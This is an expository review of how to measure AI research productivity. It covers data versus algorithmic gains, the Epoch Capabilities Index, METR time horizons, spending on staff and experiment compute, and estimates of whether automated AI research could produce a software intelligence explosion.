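The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the team extrapolated from small training runs across about five orders of magnitude of compute. A slightly different slope for the LSTMs would change the total considerably. Scale also can't easily explain the most recent progress, since Ho observes that capabilities kept improving over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

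### Is it mostly data?

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain. Its main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, which performs far better than Llama 2, from 2023, despite having almost the same design and training setup. Millidge attributes almost all of the improvement to training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 saw large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to the tasks used to test models.

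Millidge based this view on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both multiplied efficiency by 1.57 each year, or by about 15 over the whole period.

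These results support Millidge at small scale, but they may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more than large ones from carefully filtered text, because they have little capacity to spare for anything else. Their method also does not count inventions that make large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable. They tested only pretraining, mostly with multiple-choice questions. A test of programming ability might favour different data and give a different ratio.

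If data accounts for much of the gain, it affects the measurement of both research effort and output. Labs pay outside experts to write questions and worked solutions, and a count of research effort that omits this spending will make in-house researchers look more productive than they are. Measured output may also be too high, because data that closely resembles the benchmarks can raise scores more than it improves the model's work elsewhere.

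### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is a poor record of long-term progress, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho and colleagues set out the method in their 2025 paper, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that each score follows

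score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope, α, is larger when a benchmark's questions are similarly difficult, because models then go quickly from failing most of them to passing most of them.

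A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks. It uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't assume that scores grow steadily.

The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI rescales them for the published index, but points can be converted into compute. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's work to estimate that ten times the training compute, with the same methods, adds about 15 points, so one point equals about 17 per cent more compute. Because each point represents the same proportional gain, a constant number of points a year means exponential growth in equivalent compute. A rise from 140 to 154 is therefore not a 10 per cent improvement.

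In September 2026, Epoch AI put the highest score's growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. By the conversion above, this is equivalent to using 8.6 times as much compute each year. How much of that came from research depends on how fast training compute grew. Algorithmic efficiency grew about 2.2-fold a year if compute grew fourfold, which is close to its historical rate, and 8.6-fold if compute didn't grow at all. Ho's guess of 10 times a year is higher than both, so for it to be right, extra compute would probably have to raise the index by less than Cunningham and colleagues estimate.

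The index is also a single number, so it can't show that a model is strong at programming and weak at interpreting images, a pattern Ho and colleagues found in several Claude models. Its benchmarks test mathematics and reasoning more than other skills, and scores depend on how much compute a model may use while answering. The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate until some models do well on it.

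Changes in the index's growth rate are even harder to interpret. The same paper found that growth at the frontier nearly doubled after April 2024, but its method for detecting acceleration also falsely reported one an average of 38 per cent of the time in simulated data. The researchers recommend using the method only as a prompt for further investigation, and a claim about a single lab would rest on far fewer models.

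### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows the model succeeding half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It may finish them in far less than an hour, and its horizon at 80 per cent success will be shorter.

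From 2019 to 2025 the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR's researchers saw signs that the doubling time had fallen to about four months in 2024. Time horizons largely agree with the combined benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores could account for 85 per cent of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). Like the ECI, time horizons reflect growth in compute, so researchers have to subtract its effect before drawing conclusions about research.

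A model with a longer time horizon can't necessarily take over everything a person does in that time. METR's tasks have clear goals and results that can be scored, whereas researchers spend much of their day deciding what to do next. A score on those tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would choose experiments.

The most pressing problem is that the tasks are too easy for the best models. Estimating a 50 per cent horizon requires enough tasks that a model fails about half the time. If the model completes nearly all the long ones, the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the data, and a few successes or failures can change it by many hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached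 that level. Longer tasks would help, but timing each one takes days of skilled work.

### Papers, patents and code

Counts of papers and patents have the same weaknesses in AI as in other fields, and the value of ideas varies especially widely in AI. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the efficiency gains up to 2023 (measured in doublings) to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and very little to most of the other changes. Labs also keep many methods secret, so a lab could publish less in years when it discovers more.

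Lines of code measure intermediate work in research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Neither this increase nor the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic shows that the models improved faster.

### Which measure for which question

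Algorithmic efficiency at the frontier best matches economists' definition of research productivity, though estimates of it have wide margins of error. The other measures are useful for answering different questions.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How much is research improving the best models, apart from extra compute? | Algorithmic efficiency at the frontier | Small errors in the effect of compute change the estimate greatly |
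| How quickly does a known capability become cheaper? | Catch-up efficiency | Distillation relies on larger models whose compute goes uncounted |
| Which discoveries produced the gains? | Experiments that change one method or dataset at a time | Small experiments may miss gains that appear only at scale |
| How fast are the best models improving overall? | ECI | It combines the effects of research and extra compute |
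| How long are the tasks that a model can complete? | METR's time horizon | Estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks |
| How much work is a lab's staff getting through? | Code, weighted by effort | More code may not lead to better models |

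## Counting researchers, experiments and spending

AI labs do research with people and computing power, which have no natural common unit. Bloom and colleagues converted all research spending into a number of people by dividing it by a wage. That works badly for a lab that spends most of its research budget on chips, because the price of a calculation falls while wages don't. The alternative is to measure how fast each input grows and average the growth rates.

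### Staff and researchers

Total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI data that Cunningham and colleagues use. Over two years, those rates would multiply staff by four to nine. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts annual staff growth at 2x for OpenAI, 2.4x for Anthropic and 1.4x for Google DeepMind.

These figures cover far more people than just researchers. Epoch AI, whose *AI companies* database is the source of the staff estimates, looks for reports of full-time, permanent employees, including those in support roles. For Google, it counts only the main AI division, so it may miss support staff who work elsewhere in the company. It also leaves out part-time contractors who produce training data, even though better data is one of the main ways models improve.

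Total staff can also grow faster than research staff. Epoch AI found that the increase in the labs' job postings was concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. Postings show whom a lab wants to hire, not who works there, but they give reason to doubt that research teams have grown as fast as the companies. If a lab goes from 2,000 employees to 5,000 while its researchers go from 1,000 to 2,000, its total staff grows 2.5-fold but its research staff only doubles.

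Even an exact count of researchers would treat people of unequal ability as equal. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the standard growth model measures research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Weighting people by their pay makes Radford count for more than a student, but enough students could still replace him in the model.

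### Compute for experiments

Labs use most of the computing power they buy for research and development on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, with about 10 per cent going to those final runs and the rest to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

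The $5 billion figure comes from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. According to press reports, OpenAI put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. The guess makes little difference to the conclusion, since final runs would be about 12 per cent of the total if the period were one year and 8 per cent if it were three.

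The cost of the final runs is also an estimate. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, or just under a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of each final run by dividing the number of calculations it needed by the number a chip performs in an hour of real use, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rental price.

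| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 per cent, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of openly documented models.

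The remaining 80 or 90 per cent is an upper limit on experiment compute, since it includes other work such as generating synthetic data. It is also a share of spending rather than calculations, and experiments get fewer calculations per dollar than final runs. Denain and Wu explain that chips sit idle more often during research, while staff debug code or wait for the next run to start.

It is harder to establish how fast experiment compute has grown. Cunningham and colleagues use the world's total stock of AI chips as a proxy, which grows about 3.3-fold a year. The labs' own compute spending is a closer measure, but it includes the cost of serving customers. OpenAI's compute spending rose at least 2.2-fold, from just under $7 billion in 2024 to a projected $15 billion or more in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Its spending on R&D compute rose only 1.8-fold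 over the same period, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, by Epoch AI's figures.

Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year since 2023 and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company's compute and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, so much of the extra compute may have gone to serving customers.

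### Averaging the growth rates

Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by weighting each one's growth rate by its share of research spending:

growth of effort = (researchers' share × growth of researchers) + (experiment compute's share × growth of experiment compute)

Other inputs, such as the compute that runs AI research agents, enter in the same way. Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so a doubling is 0.69 and a tripling is 1.10. Logarithms are convenient because successive increases add up. For example, two doublings make 1.39, the logarithm of four.

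An invented lab, the "example lab", illustrates the rule. In one year it goes from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 and triples its experiment compute. Researchers account for 32 per cent of its research spending and experiment compute for 68 per cent.

| Input | Growth factor | Growth in logarithms | Share of spending | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2 | 0.69 | 32% | 0.22 |
| Experiment compute | 3 | 1.10 | 68% | 0.75 |
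| Research effort | 2.6 | 0.97 | 100% | 0.97 |

Effort multiplies by about 2.6 (a natural-log increase of 0.97). Counting only researchers would have given a factor of 2, which would have made each unit of effort look more productive than it was.

The split is invented but realistic. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Staff account for 30 or 31 per cent of the total at both companies if final training runs are excluded, using Denain and Wu's shares for those runs, which cover slightly different periods. Researchers' share must be lower, because the staff figures cover all employees.

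Nobody outside the frontier labs knows how they split their spending. Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments consider making companies report how their R&D spending divides among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. The paper's many authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

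The rule can also handle differences between researchers by treating each kind of researcher as a separate input. Suppose 100 of the example lab's original 1,000 researchers are senior and receive half of the pay, and all 1,000 recruits are junior. Headcount doubles, but the number of senior researchers stays the same. Junior staff grow from 900 to 1,900, an increase of 0.75 in logarithms. Weighting that by their half of the pay gives 0.37, so research labour grows by a factor of about 1.45. The example lab's figure of 0.97 assumes instead that the recruits are much like the people already there. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, and to separate researchers from engineers, so that outsiders could make this correction.

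### Why spending shares can stand in for elasticities

The weights should be the elasticities of research effort with respect to each input, but no one can observe these directly. Cunningham and colleagues show that the elasticities equal each input's share of spending if the lab does its research as cheaply as possible.

A lab that minimises cost gets the same amount of research from the last dollar it spends on each input. If another dollar spent on compute produced more research than another dollar spent on salaries, the lab could move money from salaries to compute and get more research for the same budget. It would keep moving money until the two returns were equal.

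The example lab spends $32 of every $100 of its research budget on researchers and $68 on compute for experiments. For each $100 in the budget, 1 per cent more researchers would therefore cost 32 cents, and 1 per cent more compute would cost 68 cents. Since an extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort whether it goes to researchers or compute, the gains from these two increases are in the ratio 32 to 68.

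The last step is to assume that 1 per cent more of every input gives 1 per cent more effort. The two gains must then add up to 1 per cent, so they are 0.32 and 0.68 per cent, the same as the spending shares. If S is an input's share of spending and g is its growth rate, effort grows by the sum of S × g over all inputs. The assumption doesn't restrict the model, because effort is an index whose scale economists are free to choose. λ accounts for any loss from crowding later, when effort turns into new ideas.

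Real labs may not be able to adjust their spending so easily. A lab that can't get as many chips as it wants would gain more from an extra dollar of compute than from an extra dollar of salaries, so compute's share of its spending understates how much compute matters. Long contracts can make that share overstate compute's importance instead. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and must pay for much of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Its spending in a given year may therefore reflect what managers expected to need years earlier. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares remain informative even when a lab's choices are imperfect, because they reveal what the lab believes each input is worth.

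Wrong weights cause limited error when the inputs grow at similar rates. If a chip shortage made the example lab's last dollar of compute worth twice its last dollar of salaries, the correct weights would be 19 per cent for salaries and 81 per cent for compute, and effort would grow by 1.02 instead of 0.97. Any choice of weights would give a figure between 0.69 and 1.10. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this in their calculation. They don't know the shares, but they assume that staff and experiment compute both tripled each year, so effort tripled too, whatever the weights. The weights would matter far more if one input grew a hundredfold while the others doubled.

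### Deflating total spending

One can also estimate the growth of research effort from the total research budget. Spending grows because a lab buys more or because prices rise, so the growth of effort is the growth of spending minus the growth of prices.

Suppose the example lab's salaries stay the same while the price of compute falls by a third. Doubling the researchers doubles spending on salaries, and tripling the compute at two-thirds of the price doubles spending on compute. Total spending therefore doubles, which is growth of 0.69. Average input prices change by 0.68 × −0.41, or −0.28, since salaries don't change. Subtracting −0.28 from 0.69 gives 0.97, the same answer as before.

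Using the wrong price index would change this figure. Deflating spending by wages alone gives 0.69, because it ignores the fall in compute prices. Deflating by compute prices alone gives 1.10, because it treats wages as if they had fallen too.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no ready-made price index fits AI research, because it would have to combine compute prices that fall rapidly with wages that don't. Building one requires the same spending shares as the first method, so publishing only a lab's total budget would help outsiders little. Prices are also hard to define. A new chip may cost more per hour and still be cheaper per calculation. If a lab's average salary doubles, it may be paying more for the same people or hiring better ones, and only the first is a rise in price. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask labs to publish their annual R&D spending with an index they have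 built themselves.

### Boundaries, borrowed ideas and delays

A productivity measure has to compare effort and output from the same activity. Epoch AI's review of job postings found 21 open roles at OpenAI related to custom chips and none at Anthropic. Chip designers may make OpenAI's computing cheaper, but they don't improve algorithmic efficiency, so including them would make its algorithm research look less productive than it is. Compute is also easy to miscount, because a chip's owner isn't always its user. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

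Measured productivity also depends on whether we count one lab or the whole field. A single lab's progress depends partly on research that other labs paid for. Denain and Wu list several ways this happens: publications and rumours, distillation from a competitor's model, working backwards from how that model behaves, or learning that something can be done. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If half of a lab's efficiency gain came from elsewhere, dividing the whole gain by the lab's own effort would double its apparent productivity.

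A lab that learns from others can skip experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its compute spending. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Epoch AI observes that both Chinese companies still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so borrowed ideas have not removed the need to find out what works. Measuring the whole field's effort and output avoids the problem of borrowing between labs, but requires data on every lab that contributes.

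Research also takes time to reach a released model, so Denain and Wu match each period's spending to the models released one quarter later. The delay matters because effort is growing so fast. At the example lab's rate, effort rises by 27 per cent in a quarter, so dividing a new model's gains by effort at its release, instead of a quarter earlier, understates research productivity by about a fifth. If effort grows steadily, the error is the same every year and the trend in productivity is still correct. But if a lab suddenly doubles its compute, its productivity will seem to fall sharply and then recover when the results arrive, even if its research was equally productive throughout.

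## Estimating the return to research effort

The return to research effort, r, is the ratio λ/β in the idea production function. It is the number of times algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort. Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but when progress is steady, their ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

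### The growth-rate shortcut

The idea production function makes the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, equal to R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort. Let g_A and g_R stand for the yearly growth of efficiency and of effort, both in logarithms. Rising effort pushes the growth rate of A up by λ × g_R a year, while the rising level of A pushes it down by β × g_A. If progress is steady, the two cancel out:

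λ × g_R = β × g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Suppose the example lab tripled its algorithmic efficiency in the year, while its research staff doubled and its total effort, including experiment compute, grew 2.6-fold. The natural logarithms of these increases are 1.10, 0.69 and 0.97. The estimate of r is then about 1.6 (1.10/0.69) if effort includes only staff, and about 1.1 (1.10/0.97) if it also includes experiment compute.

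In the simplest model of automated research, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is r = 1. When AI does all the research and effort rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort, but that effort produces less than another doubling of efficiency, so progress slows down.

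### Ideas can get harder to find while progress accelerates

Research productivity can fall every year while r stays above 1. If the example lab keeps repeating its year, its efficiency triples and its effort grows 2.6-fold each time, so its research productivity falls by 62 per cent a year while its r stays at 1.1. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, but fully automated research still accelerates in the simple model whenever β is below λ.

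Historical data show that the fall in research productivity reveals little about r. In Bloom and colleagues' data on computer chips, density grew by 35 per cent a year and the effective number of researchers by about 6.7 per cent, which gives an r of about 5. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used the same team's data for the whole US economy. Total factor productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014 and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so r was about 0.27. Research productivity fell somewhat faster in chips than in the economy, yet r was almost 20 times as high for chips.

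The finding that ideas are getting harder to find rules out self-sustaining acceleration with a constant number of human researchers, but it doesn't settle whether automated research would accelerate. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, AI that contributes to research adds a second feedback loop, and acceleration depends on the combined strength of both loops.

### What the shortcut gets wrong

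Erdil and colleagues compare the shortcut with three more demanding methods. Linear regression relates the growth rate in each period to effort and the level of efficiency, so it can estimate λ and β separately, but it needs frequent data and fails if measured efficiency ever stays flat or falls. Maximum likelihood adds random variation to the equation and finds the exponents that make the observed history most probable. Bayesian methods start with a wide range of plausible exponents and narrow it using whatever data exist, even a single growth rate.

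The researchers' best data on software came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day. They measured output by converting gains in playing strength into the equivalent saving in computing time, which gave 255 observations of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. The number of daily tests grew by 23 per cent a year and efficiency by 55 per cent, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. Maximum likelihood estimation gives an r of 0.83, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48.

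The two answers differ because Stockfish's efficiency did not grow at a steady rate. With those exponents, growth in testing raised the growth rate of efficiency by about 9 per cent a year (0.39 × 23), while the rising level of efficiency lowered it by about 26 per cent a year (0.48 × 55). Efficiency was growing faster than the growth in testing could sustain, and the shortcut treats that temporary pace as permanent. Even the better estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so it doesn't establish that r is below 1 for chess.

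For each of the other software fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) later extended this Bayesian approach to language models. The table combines both sets of results, taking Ho and Whitfill's figures and the range for chess from Tadepalli.

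| Field | Source | Shortcut | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Erdil and colleagues | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
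| Stockfish chess engine | Erdil and colleagues | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | – | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | – | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, except for chess, which has a 95 per cent interval. Only the ranges for SAT solvers and language models lie entirely above 1, and there is very little evidence behind the SAT solver estimate. Erdil and colleagues derived the rate of progress in SAT solvers by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law with a statement in a paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

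### Two answers for language models

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the growth of OpenAI's inputs after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In logarithms, compute spending grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85, while algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds, based on its share of research spending. Effort therefore grew by about 1.15 a year, which gives an r of 0.96, roughly half the estimate from paper counts.

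The choice of weights has little effect on r, which stays between 0.93 and 0.99 across the compute shares Ho and Whitfill considered, from 59 to 75 per cent. The assumed growth of algorithmic efficiency has a much larger effect. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess in 2026 for all of training, r would be about 2.

Both ways of measuring effort leave out research done elsewhere. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the Transformer's residual connections, which owe a good deal to work on computer vision. A measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute misses the academic research that its employees read. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic inputs have grown more slowly than the labs' own, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. But they acknowledge that ideas from outside the big labs may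 be less useful because nobody has shown that they work at the largest scale.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more confident that r is above 1. They define a software intelligence explosion as a runaway acceleration driven by better software on a fixed stock of chips. They compared the rate of progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that progress has probably been outpacing effort. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4. Forethought's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), simulates the paths that could result. Tadepalli lists its central value for r as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

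Counting only researchers raises the estimate of r, as it did for the example lab. Eth and Davidson treat compute separately as an obstacle that could prevent an explosion even if r is high enough. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new model could take months. They argue that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster.

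Ho and Whitfill instead adjust r itself. If experiment compute is fixed, AI can increase only the labour part of research effort, which has a weight of about one-third, so they divide their estimates by three. This puts all the central values below 1. Chan and colleagues use the unadjusted values, between 1.2 and 1.9, and conclude that full automation could radically accelerate progress if no other bottleneck emerged. The same estimates support opposite conclusions, depending on how well extra labour can substitute for compute.

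### Separating efficiency from capability

All of these estimates treat better AI as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could match a great researcher. This objection leads to a model with separate returns for efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the research output AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

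Self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns to research effort to be above 1 for both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves fast enough, the lab has to spread a fixed amount of compute over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the return to efficiency with the growth-rate shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year) by that of research staff (0.86 a year). The estimate is 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52.

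To estimate the return for capability, Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon, which has grown by 1.93 a year since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth, or 0.89 a year, to better software. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people, so the share of research that only people can do shrinks by about 1.16 a year. Because research tasks depend on one another, this raises the ceiling on total research output more than proportionally, by about 3.0 a year. Dividing that 3.0 by the growth in staff gives a return of about 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

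The capability estimate assumes that the lengths of 96 test tasks, mostly in software, match the mix of work in an AI lab. This is a strong assumption because the tasks are so neatly defined. But even if the true return to capability were half the estimate, it would still be above 1, so the return to efficiency is more likely to be decisive. Tadepalli's simulations vary all the inputs within their plausible ranges, and efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of runs.

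Efficiency growth is also the input whose estimates vary most. Tadepalli's 0.92 pools four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17. Using the lowest alone would give a return of 0.1, and the highest would give 1.4. The denominator is also questionable, because it includes only staff. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply a denominator of 1.15 for OpenAI's staff and compute together, which would give a return of 0.8.

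### Mistaking compute for ideas

Growth in compute can inflate estimates of r in two ways. First, estimates that count only authors or staff leave it out of research effort. Second, it can raise measured output. Chan and colleagues point out that labs were scaling up their compute throughout the period these estimates cover, so gains attributed to better software may have depended on having more chips, as much of the Transformer's advantage seems to.

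Suppose a third of the example lab's logarithmic efficiency gain came from using a known method in a bigger training run. Its research would then account for growth of 0.73 instead of 1.10, and r would fall from 1.1 to 0.76. A lab that automated its research without adding chips would not get that third of the gain again.

Historical data can't easily separate the effects of research and compute, because the two rose together. Erdil and colleagues had a similar problem with data on the US economy. Research effort and productivity had a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could estimate the ratio of the two more easily, but only by assuming that research had some effect. The data alone could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no influence on productivity.

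Progress can attract research effort as well as result from it, because people and money tend to move into a field when it looks promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding a factor that affects progress only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor for chess and found nothing suitable.

The data on AI are also sparse. Fitting the equation with even simple random variation takes at least four data points, but Ho and Whitfill had only a single average growth rate for language models. They had to assume that progress was constant, although the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. Some of the fitted values of λ are above 1, which would mean that researchers become more productive as more of them work at once. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic and hope that the ratio is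 more reliable than the separate exponents.

### When progress stops being steady

The shortcut is least reliable when automation changes the pace of research, which is when people most want to know r. In the earlier example of a lab with λ and β both equal to 1, where AI agents cause a one-time extra doubling of effort, the true r stays at 1 throughout. But in the year the agents arrive, effort quadruples and efficiency triples, so the shortcut gives an r of 0.79. The next year, effort doubles as usual and efficiency grows 2.33-fold, which gives 1.22. An observer could conclude first that automation had failed and then that an explosion had begun.

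Research effort also becomes harder to measure as AI agents do more of the work. Tadepalli can use staff growth to measure research labour because AI supplied only a small part of it over most of the period studied. Once agents do a large share, counting only staff understates the growth of effort and makes the estimate of r too high.

### Training efficiency may be the wrong measure

Existing estimates of r for AI mostly use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a lab can run on its chips depends on inference efficiency, the compute needed to run a model of a given ability. Chan and colleagues explain that when inference efficiency doubles, the lab can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher, so research effort doubles. Doubling training efficiency gives the lab a more capable model instead, and nobody knows how many copies of the old model would equal it.

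Standard estimates of r could be too low or too high. They are too low if a more capable model might have ideas that no number of weaker ones would have had. Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and from software that helps models use tools. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence itself has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so using it as the measure of output would give a lower r. Tadepalli's main source for efficiency growth is a study of the falling cost of running open models. That cost is closer to the right quantity, but the study covers only a small set of models over a year and a half.

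### Replacing history with experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the historical data and would now learn more from experiments. One of their proposals is to randomly assign compute budgets to groups of researchers and measure how much each group improves its algorithms. In the historical data, the labs with the most compute also tend to have the most researchers, and perhaps the best ones. Random assignment would remove that correlation, so researchers could attribute differences between the groups' results to compute.

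They also propose training models at several sizes to see whether methods discovered in small runs still work in large ones. If they do, a lab could make progress with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would be less of a constraint. Otherwise, experiments would have to grow along with the models.

Further experiments would measure how much progress comes from better data, by controlling which algorithms and which data go into each model. Patel and Han (2026) compared training recipes and datasets in this way, but only at small scale. Ho and Whitfill think that if much of the progress comes from better data, a software intelligence explosion could be less likely. They don't think this would rule one out, because AI systems can filter data, check it and generate new problems to learn from.

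The most informative experiments are the hardest to carry out. Testing whether a method works at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have. A trial lasting a few months could estimate λ and the weight of each input, but not β, which describes how returns change over many doublings of efficiency. Estimating β would take years of observation, or a lab's internal records of how much effort each past improvement took.

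## How cheap AI labour changes the count

Any estimate of r depends on the amount of research effort, which AI agents make much harder to count. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for instance by writing code, running it and reading the results. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than its people did. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

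### People only, or every agent

OpenAI hasn't published how much faster its algorithms improved as a result. Suppose they improved 25 per cent faster, with the same staff and the same chips for experiments. Progress per person would rise by 25 per cent, as if ideas had become easier to find. But if every agent-workday counts as a researcher's workday, the lab would have 4.1 times as much labour as its staff alone provide, and progress per worker would fall by about 70 per cent.

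Neither figure is evidence about ideas. The first leaves the agents out of research effort. The second counts an hour of agent runtime the same as an hour of a skilled person's time, even if the agent spends it repeating a failed fix.

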